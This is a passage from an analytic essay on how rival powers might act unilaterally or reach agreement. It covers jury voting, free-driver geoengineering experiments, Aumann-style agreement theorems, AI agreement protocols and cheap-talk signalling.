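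The analysis follows Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work on juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If a conviction needs a unanimous vote, any one juror can force an acquittal, much as any one scientist can publish alone. Jurors who reason as the scientists do sometimes vote to convict against their private judgment. As a result, the unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

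The outcome for the scientists is better than the naive one but far from good. Suppose there are five scientists, each impression is right 75% of the time, publication is as likely to be good as bad, and both mistakes are equally bad. Each scientist with a favourable impression then publishes with a probability of 43%.

| | Naive scientists | Rational scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful paper published, group of 5 | 76% | 43% |
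| Harmful paper published, very large group | nearly 100% | 42% |
| Beneficial paper lost, group of 5 | 0.1% | 14% |
| Beneficial paper lost, very large group | nearly 0% | 19% |

As the group grows, each scientist becomes less likely to publish, which almost cancels the effect of having more scientists who could. The risk of a harmful publication settles at a fixed level instead of rising towards certainty. That level depends heavily on how accurate the scientists' impressions are and how they weigh one mistake against the other. A majority vote among the same five would be wrong only about 10% of the time, because it would use all five impressions directly and nobody would have to guess at them from silence.

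### What another power's refusal reveals

When a power with different values refuses to act, the others have to judge how much its refusal reflects a pessimistic forecast and how much it reflects dislike of the outcome.

Suppose V and each e_j have variance 1, V has mean 0, and power j's reading of the initiative is V + w_j + e_j. The readings have variance 2 + τ², of which V contributes 1, so someone who knows nothing else about the initiative should estimate V as the reading divided by 2 + τ². If power j reports a reading of −1, the estimate falls from 0 to −0.5 when values are shared (τ = 0), to −0.33 when τ is 1, and to only −0.09 when τ is 3.

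Powers often see only that another has held back, and not how strongly it objects. In that case the inference weakens more slowly:

| Spread of values (τ) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of V if the other power reports −1 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.09 |
| Estimate of V if the other power only holds back | −0.56 | −0.46 | −0.24 |

The second row assumes that the other power acts whenever its reading is above zero. This row falls less steeply because readings are more extreme when values are widely spread. In such a group, a power that holds back usually has a reading well below zero, while a report of −1 is mild. So silence is still some evidence about V even among powers with very different aims, though at τ = 3 it is less than half as strong as among powers that agree.

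Several refusals together can still outweigh a power's own judgment, unless the powers' values differ too much. Suppose one power knows its own values and subtracts them from its reading, leaving V + e_i = +1, while four others each report −1. If values are shared, the combined estimate of V is −0.5, and the first power should defer to the others. The estimate rises to −0.25 if τ is 1 and to +0.25 if τ is 3. In the last case, the first power may reasonably still believe that the initiative's common component is positive, even though all four others object. This assumes that the four offsets are independent. If the four belong to one alliance and share the same interests, their objections should carry even less weight.

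The optimist can learn more if it knows what the others want. Suppose it knows that power j has an offset of −3, perhaps because the initiative would cool the planet and j is a cold country that expects poorer harvests. If j's reading is −1, then j's estimate of V must be +2. Its objection is therefore evidence in favour of the initiative, because it is milder than j's interests alone would produce. A power that knew nothing about those interests would treat the same reading as evidence against the initiative.

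This reasoning applies to a selfish power too. Bidders for oil rights shade their bids purely to protect their own profits. Suppose the earlier optimist, facing four objections with τ = 1, has an offset of +0.2. On its own evidence it would put V at +0.5, since its reading deserves only half weight, and would value the initiative at +0.7. Taking the objections into account lowers its estimate of V to −0.25, so the initiative is worth −0.05 to it and it should hold back. It needs no concern for the other four to do so, because acting would be a mistake by its own standards. With an offset of +2 it would act despite the objections, and by the same standards it would be right to.

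So self-interest supports only part of the original correction. It gives a power a reason to reduce e_i but none to reduce w_i. The resulting threshold is best for that power but may be much too low for the group. The argument also requires that the power doesn't mind who acts, because only then can it ignore the cases in which someone else acts first. In a race for control of distant galaxies, a power that holds back may lose them to a rival, so its choice matters even when others are about to act. It then has to weigh the chance that it is the only one who wants to act, and so is probably wrong, against the chance that others want to act too and will claim the galaxies first.

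### The free driver

Even if every power corrected its errors perfectly, the power whose values most favoured the initiative would still decide for everyone. Economists have studied this problem in solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet with aerosols. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) puts the cost at roughly eight billion dollars a year, which a single medium-sized economy could afford alone. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to free-ride on the efforts of others and the world does too little. Geoengineering is cheap enough to create the opposite danger, a "free driver" country that does as much as it likes and imposes its chosen temperature on everyone else.

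In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred level of geoengineering and loses if the actual level is higher or lower. He calls geoengineering a "gob" because it is a good for some countries and a bad for others. If countries act independently, the one that wants the most geoengineering keeps adding it until the world reaches that country's preferred level. Every country that prefers less loses. This is the same structure as the unilateralist's curse, except that the largest preference determines the outcome instead of the largest error.

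Weitzman compares this with the outcome that minimizes total loss across all the world's citizens, and he proposes a voting rule that would achieve it. He counts each unit of excess as a larger loss than each unit of shortfall because he thinks overdoing geoengineering is probably riskier than underdoing it. He suggests a ratio of three to one, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. His result also depends on it being hard for one country to undo what another has done. If anyone could reverse the cooling for free, he expects anarchy with no definite outcome. Releasing self-replicating probes would clearly be irreversible.

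Governments deciding on real geoengineering would differ in both their values and their estimates. Harding et al. (2024), in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, estimate that in a world 2.5°C above preindustrial temperatures, cooling by 1°C would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year by 2080. The possible range runs from 2.7 million deaths prevented to 1.2 million added, so well-meaning governments could disagree even about whether cooling would save lives. But mortality would fall in many hot, poor regions and rise in some cold, rich ones. A forecast precise enough to settle the disagreement about total deaths would also give the governments of those cold regions a more exact estimate of what they stood to lose.

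In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) tested the free-driver effect in a laboratory where the players knew all the consequences in advance. They recruited 144 students at the University of Bologna for six sessions of 24 and put them into teams of two. They used teams because pairs tend to decide more rationally than individuals, and because governments also decide collectively. The instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team chose how much to "produce", and its group's total production affected everyone in the group.

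Each team started each round with 150 points. It lost 4 points for every unit it produced and 10 points for every unit by which the group's total differed from its ideal. The ideals were 2, 6 and 10, and all the teams knew them. After ten rounds in pairs, the teams played fifteen rounds in groups of six, with two teams for each ideal. Such a group has the highest combined earnings when its total is 6. But as long as the total is below 10, a team with an ideal of 10 can produce another unit at a loss of 4 points and avoid losing 10, so the total should in theory reach 10.

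That is almost exactly what happened. The average total was 9.8, and the teams with the highest ideal did 86% of the production. The groups earned 82% of the largest possible sum, and the teams with an ideal of 10 earned about 65% more than those with an ideal of 2. This is the model's all-values case, because nobody had a mistaken estimate of what production would do. The groups still produced far more than was best for them.

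Whether the free drivers produced "too much" again depends on the comparison. Measured by total earnings, unilateral action was worse than a good agreement but better than a complete ban, which would have earned a group about 75% of the largest possible sum by the payoff formula. The teams with an ideal of 2 would still have preferred the ban. If each unit of excess hurt three times as much as each unit of shortfall, as Weitzman suggests, the best total for these six teams would be 2 instead of 6 by his formula. Two people who accepted every result of the experiment could therefore disagree about how far the free drivers had overshot.

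In half the sessions, the researchers also let teams undo one another's production, as countries might release particles or gases that warm the planet again. In theory this brings the total down to 6, but at great expense, because the teams at the two extremes work against each other as hard as they can. The average total was 5.97, but groups hit exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. The total was zero or less in about 23% of rounds and 15 or more in about 16%. Earnings fell to 34% of the largest possible sum, half of what theory predicted.

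| Average points per round | Ideal of 2 | Ideal of 6 | Ideal of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams can only produce | 70 | 109 | 115 |
| Teams can also undo production | 33 | 67 | 23 |

The ability to fight back left all three kinds of team worse off, even those it might have been expected to protect. Wasted effort accounted for only a third of the loss. The rest came from totals that were too high or too low, because many teams avoided extreme moves, apparently to prevent escalation, and nobody could predict what the others would do. The swings shrank over fifteen rounds of practice but never disappeared, and powers facing a single irreversible initiative would not get that practice.

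The main result about free drivers is convincing because it closely matches the theory and the incentive behind it is simple. The figures for fighting back are less certain, since they come from only six groups of students playing for about 20 euros each. Real governments could also threaten force, which might deter a free driver or start a war. And the teams could not talk to the other teams in their group or offer them points to produce less, so they could not reach the agreement that would have left the group richer.

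## What the agreement theorems prove and where they stop

Powers, unlike the teams in the Bologna experiment, can usually talk to one another, and talking might settle at least the part of their dispute that comes from different estimates. The best-known reason to expect this is a theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people start from the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence and never reveal it.

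### The theorem and its proof

Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know both posteriors, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that each person updates by Bayes' rule, which here means dropping the possibilities that the evidence excludes and keeping the relative odds of the rest.

To model what a person knows, Aumann divides all possible states of the world into cells. The person learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. Two powers with different sources of information divide the same states differently. The proof then takes five steps:

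1. Start from the true state. Collect every state that A or B thinks possible there, then every state that either would think possible in any of those, and so on until nothing new turns up. Call the resulting set P. It consists of whole cells of A's, and also of whole cells of B's.
2. If A's posterior is common knowledge, it is the same number, a, in every one of A's cells in P. Otherwise someone, at some level of "A knows that B knows", would have to allow that A might hold a different opinion.
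3. Within each of these cells, the event takes up a fraction a of the probability. It therefore takes up a fraction a of P as a whole.
4. By the same reasoning about B, whose posterior is b, the event takes up a fraction b of P.
5. Because both powers use the same prior, there is only one such fraction, so a = b.

The two can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states. A knows whether the true state is among the first two or the last two, and B knows only whether it is the fourth. Both estimate the probability that it is the first or the fourth. If it is in fact the first, A's posterior is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. The theorem doesn't apply because B cannot rule out the third state, in which A would be unsure whether B's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

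Aumann adds that two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by sharing them. Powers with opposed interests may have reason to misreport theirs, but even honest powers face the difficulties below.

### Reaching agreement by talking

Aumann's proof concerns the end of a conversation. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that the conversation reaches that end, as they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). In their setup, two Bayesians with the same prior take turns announcing their posteriors. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced something else. If there are finitely many states, the two Bayesians eventually stop changing their minds, and by then they agree.

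Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. A knows which of {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and B knows which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Both want to estimate the probability that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1.

| Announcement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | States 7, 8 and 9, where A would have announced 0 |
| B: 1/2 | States 5 and 6, where B would have announced 0 |
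| A: 1/3 | State 4, where A would have announced 1 |
| B: 1/3 | Nothing more, since they now agree |

B revises its estimate because A repeats the same one. A's first estimate of 1/3 was compatible with state 4, but in that state B's reply would have made A certain of the event. When A says 1/3 again, B can rule out state 4 and lowers its estimate from 1/2.

In Aumann's kind of agreement, B treats A's opinion as a clue to what A has seen, rather than meeting A halfway as it might in a negotiation. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, stresses this distinction. The theorem gives no reason to split the difference.

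Two parties can also agree without using all their evidence. In one of the review's examples, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and ask how likely it is that they rolled the same number. Each thinks the probability is 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree from the start and their announcements reveal nothing. If both rolled a six, they would become certain of the match by showing each other the dice. Cases like this are rare in the sense that slightly loaded dice would remove the problem. Their probabilities would then range from 16.4% to 17.0% depending on the number rolled, and each announcement would reveal the number. But governments do not forecast to a tenth of a percentage point, so two powers that exchange only rounded forecasts could easily agree without learning each other's evidence, as Alice and Bob do.

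People who already agree can also learn from talking. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and don't know whether they saw the same one. Both saw heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When they find out that they agree, they both move to about 94%. If they then told each other which flip they had seen, they would move to about 99% if the flips were different and return to 90% if they were the same. Two powers whose intelligence services both report a 90% chance of success face the same uncertainty, because the services may have relied on a single informant.

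A long deadlock, on the other hand, is poor evidence that two powers differ in anything deeper than information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a conversation between rational people with the same prior, provided nobody contradicts a speaker who has claimed complete certainty. One party could maintain 25% and the other 75% for a hundred rounds before they suddenly agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis find some hope in this for polarised public debate. But it also means that outsiders cannot tell from the transcript of a negotiation whether the parties have different evidence, different priors or no wish to agree.

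### How much talk approximate agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson 2005) shows that two honest Bayesians with a common prior will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have estimates within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) messages. The bound does not depend on how much either of them knows. Aaronson had expected to find that agreement could take far too many messages to be practical, which would have left the agreement theorem with little practical importance.

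The proof tracks the square of each party's estimate, averaged over all states according to the prior. An estimate of a probability lies between 0 and 1, so this average cannot exceed 1. As long as the two parties' estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the listener's average square after each message exceeds the speaker's by more than δε². This can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

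The bound is 64 messages for two parties to bring their estimates within 25 percentage points of each other three times out of four. Aaronson remarks that the world would be remarkably different if any two people could do even that well on global warming after an hour's conversation. The bound rises to 8,000 messages for estimates within five points 95% of the time, which AI systems could exchange far more easily than diplomats could. The messages can be short, because each speaker only needs to report whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or close to what an onlooker who had heard only the conversation would expect. If there are more than two parties and they can all address one another, the bound grows in proportion to their number.

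The bound has two weaknesses. First, the probability 1 − δ comes from the shared prior, so it is the probability that both parties assign to agreeing. If the prior is badly wrong about the world, they may not agree. Second, an ideal Bayesian needs enormous computing power. Aaronson shows how agents with limited resources could imitate one, but the computation required grows exponentially as the margins shrink, and he concedes that the procedure is not yet practical.

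Aaronson also points out that such a conversation hardly resembles an argument between people. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice answers that she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because he will take her opinion as seriously as if he had formed it himself. Few people expect that when they enter a dispute. Neither the length of the conversation nor how much the people know explains why, so Aaronson concludes that the most likely reason is that people don't share a prior.

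### Would rival powers share a prior?

The case for a common prior goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann took the argument seriously but noticed that his own theorem might count against it, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, which the theorem rules out for Bayesians with a common prior. He thought this was inconclusive, since each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias in handling evidence.

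Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let everyone have a personal utility function but not a personal prior. In Savage's theory, both come from the individual's own choices, so it seems arbitrary to treat only one as personal. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, doubts that the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. If the model's states only record what people now believe about the world and about each other, there was no earlier stage at which they held a prior, and it is hard to interpret the claim that they shared one. If there was such a stage, Gul argues, the model departs from the Bayesian view.

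Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, replies by asking where priors come from. He imagines each person before they learn which priors everyone will receive, and calls their beliefs at that point pre-priors. People may have different pre-priors, but consistency requires each person's actual prior to equal their pre-prior updated on which priors everyone received.

Under Hanson's condition, people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior. Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one believes that the universe is finite and the other believes that it is infinite. They attribute the disagreement to their different priors. Neither can then think that nature was just as likely to have swapped their priors in a finite universe as in an infinite one. Each has to believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only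 in circumstances where a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior does not track the truth in this way. That is hard to believe about a tendency inherited through genes, because genes do not make one sibling more optimistic in worlds where optimism is justified.

Hanson's condition gives one answer to Morris. A prior is supposed to be a guide to how things are, so someone who finds that it arose by accident has a reason to distrust it. A power that learned that its wish to win arose by accident could keep wanting to win without inconsistency, because a wish isn't supposed to be a guide to anything. Only a moral realist would have to extend Hanson's argument to values.

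As Hanson's title states, his argument allows powers to keep different priors if they dispute the origins of those priors, for instance if each believes that its own institutions are better at selecting sound judgments. Someone could also reject his condition on the grounds that we can judge whether a process produces reliable beliefs only by relying on beliefs we already have, so there may be no independent way to evaluate a prior. But this reply would protect almost any conviction, including one that a scientist had put into someone's brain as an experiment. Hanson seems right that discovering such an origin should make a person doubt the belief, even if his condition doesn't settle what should replace it. The argument has not attracted much interest. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson counted 17 citations in twelve years.

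*Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) replaces the theorem's common prior with local consistency. Roughly, two people with the same information about their situation must assign the same probabilities, but otherwise their probabilities may differ. Together with some conditions on each person's own beliefs, this rules out common certainty of disagreement.

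Yang and Brandenburger also warn that a shared prior may not prevent disagreement. In their example, Alice and Bob share a prior that makes them both certain of one state, but the true state is another. The prior gave no probability to what has happened, so Bayes' rule does not determine what they should believe next. Alice becomes certain of an event, Bob becomes certain that it is false, and both are certain of this disagreement. Yang and Brandenburger exclude this case by requiring that anything a person is certain of also be part of that person's information. Powers that live through the arrival of AGI may well see events that they had all dismissed as impossible, and a shared prior would not then ensure that they reacted in the same way.

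The AI systems of rival powers might be closer to a common prior than their governments are. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) suggests that a model trained largely on human-generated data may start with a prior close to that of the humans it works with. By the same reasoning, two systems trained on much the same books and websites should start close to each other. One power may also give its system secret intelligence reports, but those are evidence, and Aumann's theorem allows for different evidence. The priors would differ to the extent that the developers' design and training choices led the two systems to draw different conclusions from the same data.

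Hanson's question is unusually easy to ask about such systems because their developers know how they were trained. If two systems differ only in the random numbers used to start training, and one gives the initiative a 40% chance and the other 70%, neither power has grounds to prefer its own system's estimate. A power does have grounds if its system has the better record on past forecasts, and it can show that record to its rival. A government that rewarded its system for optimistic forecasts about national projects has no good reason to believe those forecasts.

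The economist Ziv Hellman has shown that if two priors differ but are close in a suitable sense, posteriors that are common knowledge must also be close. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* likewise disputes the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior. So a small difference in priors between rival systems would limit agreement but not eliminate it.

### The same odds and opposite choices

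Suppose the powers are honest, share a prior, talk for as long as necessary, and agree that the initiative has a 60% chance of success. A would gain 10 from success and lose 5 from failure. B would gain 4 from success and lose 20 from failure.

| | Power A | Power B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | +10 | +4 |
| Value of failure | −5 | −20 |
| Expected value at a 60% chance of success | +4 | −5.6 |
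| Chance of success needed to favour acting | above 33% | above 83% |

A wants to act and B wants A to hold back, although they agree on every fact, including the odds. Aumann's theorem does not resolve this disagreement, because its proof compares probabilities of an event and does not involve utilities. Exchanging posteriors therefore leaves the offsets w_A and w_B unchanged. If V is the average of the two expected values, −0.8, the offsets are +4.8 and −4.8.

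The last row of the table shows when sharing evidence could resolve the disagreement. If the pooled evidence put the chance of success above 83%, both powers would favour the initiative, and if it put the chance below 33%, both would oppose it. Between those figures, they disagree however well informed they are. The more their values differ, the wider this range tends to be. If their values were identical, the range would shrink to a single point, and whenever they agreed about the odds they would also agree about what to do.

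Talking can even start a quarrel, as in the earlier case of two powers that held back for different reasons. If an honest exchange of views raised A's estimate from 30% to 60%, A would want to act instead of holding back. B might then offer A something to hold back, but they would be bargaining rather than exchanging evidence.

### Agreement about what to do

Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 extended Aumann's result from probabilities to actions. Their theorem implies that if two agents' chosen actions are common knowledge, the actions are the same. But it needs two further premises, so the powers may not avoid the problem by discussing actions instead of probabilities.

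One premise is that both agents follow the same decision rule, meaning that they would do the same thing given the same information. The literature calls such agents like-minded. The other premise is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. It requires that if an agent would take the same action after learning A as after learning B, where A and B cannot both be true, the agent would also take that action after learning only that A or B is true.

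The proof resembles Aumann's. Let P again be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that A acts and B holds back. The rule then prescribes acting in each of A's cells in P, so by the sure-thing principle it prescribes acting when P is the only information. The same reasoning applied to B's cells shows that it prescribes holding back when P is the only information. A single rule cannot prescribe both, so if their actions are common knowledge, A and B must choose the same one.

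The contradiction disappears if the powers follow different rules. If A's rule is to act when the chance of success is above 33%, and B's is to act when it is above 83%, then on the information P, which puts the chance at 60%, A acts and B holds back, and both powers can know this. For powers that maximise expected utility, following the same rule in every possible dispute comes close to having the same utility function. An agreement theorem about actions therefore needs the assumption of shared values, which Aumann's theorem did not need.

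Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected in 1990 that the second premise is also suspect, because it requires the rule to produce recommendations for states of knowledge that nobody could be in. In the nine-state example, A always knows whether the state is in {1,2,3} or in {4,5,6}. But the sure-thing principle requires a recommendation for an A who knows only that the state is one of the six. No such A exists in the model, so it is unclear what that recommendation means or why it should match the others.

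The objection is serious for a decision rule that only lists what to do in each situation, as a treaty or a military doctrine might, because such a list doesn't cover situations that cannot arise. It is weaker for powers that maximise expected utility, because a prior and a utility function determine the best action for any set of states, whether or not anyone could have exactly that information. But the first premise is also most plainly false for these powers when their values differ.

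### Why information alone gives no reason to trade

Powers with a common prior also cannot have common knowledge that they both expect to gain from a bet. Suppose B will pay A 1 if the initiative succeeds, and A will pay B 1 if it fails. A expects to gain if it thinks success is more likely than failure, and B expects to gain if it thinks failure is more likely. If it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, A's expected gain is positive in each of its cells in P, and therefore across P as a whole. The same holds for B. But whatever A wins B loses, and they weigh the states by the same prior, so their expected gains across P sum to zero and cannot both be positive.

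A faces a version of the winner's curse, because B's eagerness to bet suggests that B has seen evidence that the initiative will fail.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version in 1982, known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose that traders who share a prior and don't seek out risk have already made every exchange that would benefit them, and each then receives some private information. The theorem shows that it can't be common knowledge that they all want to trade again. If it could, they would have benefited from agreeing beforehand to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose, which contradicts the assumption that they had already made every beneficial exchange.

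So if two powers with a common prior openly agree on a deal, something other than their private information must explain it. They might want different things, for example. An impatient power might trade distant galaxies for resources it can use now, and both powers could be pleased with the exchange while agreeing on every forecast.

They may also differ in their attitude to risk. Suppose one power's only asset is a claim with an even chance of bringing it 100 star systems or nothing. If its utility is the square root of the number of systems it holds, the claim's expected utility is 5, the same as 25 systems for certain. A power that values each additional system equally would give up to 50 for the claim. Trading the claim for between 25 and 50 systems therefore makes both better off, and neither thinks the other has misjudged the odds.

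The theorem has a partial converse, due to Yossi Feinberg and Dov Samet. If two agents do not share a prior, there is some bet that both would always expect to win. Two powers could in principle test for a shared prior by checking whether their AI systems would still bet against each other after fully exchanging opinions. The test would be hard to interpret for the reason Aumann gave Savage, since a power might bet on failure only because it would need the winnings most if failure occurred.

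These results also depend on how well the agents reason, and Geanakoplos (1989) works out which errors in handling information each one can tolerate. The result that agents cannot agree to disagree tolerates the most. The result that they cannot have common knowledge that they are speculating tolerates fewer, and the result that they cannot speculate in equilibrium tolerates the fewest. Agents who reason well enough never to agree to disagree could therefore still make bets that ideal reasoners would refuse. The paper's epigraph is Sherlock Holmes's remark about the dog that did nothing in the night-time, and correcting for the unilateralist's curse also requires learning from inaction.

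### Agreement protocols for AI

Several recent papers turn these theorems into procedures an AI system could follow. They weaken Aumann's assumptions about reasoning and priors, but each makes an assumption about goals that rival powers might not satisfy.

Nayebi analyses how long it takes several agents, human or artificial, to agree on the expected value of several functions, without assuming that they begin with a common prior. Two agents considering one function need at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. The D term, which is absent from Aaronson's bound, appears because the agents have to find a common prior as they talk. If a situation has forty features that may each be present or absent, D is over a trillion. The general bound is far larger for agents with limited computing power. Even with a single state, a common prior and very loose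 margins, it has about 26 billion digits. This bound covers the worst cases, and real conversations might be much shorter. But Nayebi also proves that no procedure can avoid long conversations when the number of functions or agents is exponentially large.

The functions the agents discuss are supposed to represent what the human wants. Nayebi explains that the AI is meant to match something the human "already internally prefers", so the human has good reason to cooperate. Rival powers have no such reason to adopt each other's priorities. They could still use the procedure to agree on the chance that the initiative succeeds, or even on its value to each of them. If it worked, both would agree that the initiative is worth +4 to A and −5.6 to B, but they would still disagree about whether it should go ahead.

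*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement of full Bayesian reasoning. In its main example, a doctor and a predictive model see different facts about each patient and take turns stating their predictions. Each needs only to be calibrated given the other's previous prediction. For example, among the cases in which the model said 70% just after the doctor said 50%, the outcome should have occurred 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for the doctor's replies to the model. For all but a fraction δ of patients, the two then come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either's initial predictions.

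Calibration is much easier to achieve than Bayesian perfection, and developers can adapt any existing model to achieve it. But it is measured over a long series of cases whose outcomes the parties see. Rival powers could build such a record on harvests, elections or accident rates. They would have no such record for the first release of self-replicating probes, and a system calibrated on ordinary questions might not be calibrated on that one.

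In another version of the protocol, the doctor and the model exchange only recommended treatments. They then agree even faster, in at most 1/(εδ) rounds, and the final recommendations are better than the initial ones according to the doctor's utility function, which the model also uses to choose its recommendations. The proof depends on this shared utility function because it works by showing that the doctor's utility rises as the conversation goes on. If the model served an insurance company that wanted cheaper treatments, the two could agree perfectly about the patient's prospects and keep recommending different treatments.

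Even parties with the same goal may settle on a poor action. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), agents tell each other only which action they think best, and the value of the action they agree on can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves a more encouraging result about forecasts. When two Bayesians agree, their shared forecast is at least as accurate as the best linear function of everything either has observed. That guarantee holds for any prior, but it would not help Alice and Bob with their dice. They were stuck at a forecast of 1/6, and no sum of one term for each die predicts a match better than that constant.

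*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) does allow for different goals. A user consults several AI systems, each of which wants her to act in its own interest. The paper assumes that her utility function is approximately a weighted average of theirs. Under this assumption, if one perfectly aligned system could have taught her the best action, she also learns it in every equilibrium of the competition between the biased systems. A neutral body could in principle get good advice this way from the AI systems of rival powers, without any of them giving up its own aims.

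If such a body gave equal weight to A and B in the example above, it would value success at +7 and failure at −12.5. At a 60% chance of success, the initiative would be worth −0.8, so the body would decide against it. The result guarantees only that Alice learns what is best by her own standard, and it assumes that she makes the decision. A would still expect to gain 4 from the initiative and can go ahead alone.

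## Sharing evidence, voting and deferring when interests differ

Power A in that example could hear from a neutral adviser that the initiative would do more harm than good overall, agree, and still go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues designed their corrections for groups in which nobody would want to go ahead knowing that. One of those corrections, extra caution by each power on its own, still removes some mistakes when values differ. The others are sharing evidence, voting, and deferring to a single decision-maker.

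This example uses the same five powers, with V = −1 and a total variance of 1. The table shows the chance that the initiative goes ahead if the powers report their evidence honestly and keep any agreement they have made.

| | All error | Half and half | All values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each power may act alone | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| The powers pool their evidence, then each may act alone | 1% | 37% | 58% |
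| One power, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| A majority vote decides | 3% | 3% | 3% |

As before, pooling evidence removes only errors. A vote or a designated decision-maker restricts who may act, so it prevents as much action when the powers disagree about values as when they disagree about facts. But the table is based on the assumption that the powers will be honest and comply, and both are easy only for powers that want the same thing.

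### What unverifiable reports can convey

A power that shares the others' values has no reason to exaggerate, because it would mislead them into a choice that it would regret too. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey through cheap talk to a listener who wants something slightly different. Cheap talk means statements that take no effort or expense to make and that the listener cannot check.

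Suppose power B is about to cool the planet by between 0 and 1°C. The amount that would suit B best, m, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only power A, which has better climate models, knows what it is. A wants more cooling than that by a fixed amount b, so its ideal is m + b. Each power's loss is the square of the difference between the actual cooling and its ideal.

Let b be 0.05. If B believed every number it heard, A would add 0.05 to the truth. B would expect this and subtract 0.05, A would then add more, and B would soon learn nothing from exact numbers. But B can believe A if A chooses among a few broad grades, because A could then exaggerate only by a whole grade or more, which would often move B further than A wants.

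| A's message | Range of m | B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

B responds to each message with the midpoint of the range that message covers. At the first cut, where m is 0.133, A's ideal is 0.183, which is halfway between B's responses to "low" (0.067) and "middle" (0.30), so A doesn't mind which of the two it sends. A prefers to say "low" if m is any lower and "middle" if m is a little higher, so it has no reason to lie.

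*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Dean (2017), derives the general rule for how many grades A can use. The condition at the cuts makes each grade wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. With N grades, the lowest has width 1/N − 2(N−1)b. That width must be positive, so A can use at most the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b < 1.

| Difference in ideals (b) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 or more |
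|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most grades A can convey | 22 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With a single grade, A conveys nothing. The words are only a convention, and Dean remarks that the speaker could use the names of football teams. There is always an equilibrium in which A talks at random and B ignores it, so even powers with similar aims may fail to communicate. Crawford and Sobel show that, under standard assumptions, equilibrium messages always sort the possibilities into grades in this way. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and leaves the theorem intact.

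A's temptation to exaggerate hurts A as well as B. With three grades, B's average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing and zero if it knew m. A's average loss is 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if B knew m. Before learning m, A would therefore prefer to be unable to lie.

Powers can communicate even less when the decision is yes or no. Power A in the last section favours the initiative if its chance of success is above 33%, and power B only if the chance is above 83%. Suppose that the initiative needs B's help, that only A knows the chance, and that B considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. A will recommend the initiative whenever the chance is above 33%, so B will take a recommendation to mean a chance of 67% on average. That is below the 83% B requires, so B will refuse whatever A says. If B had required only 60%, it would have followed A's advice.

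Cheap talk is more useful for coordinating than for persuading. In another of Dean's examples, villagers can hunt successfully only if they all take part, and each privately knows how much effort it would take him. A successful hunt is worth 1 unit of effort to each villager, and the effort required ranges from zero to slightly more than 1. Without talking, nobody hunts, because nobody can count on all the others to join. If the villagers first announce "yes" or "no", everyone whose effort would be below 1 says yes, and they all hunt if everyone said yes. A villager whose effort would be above 1 gains nothing from a false yes, since he would stay at home and the hunt would fail.

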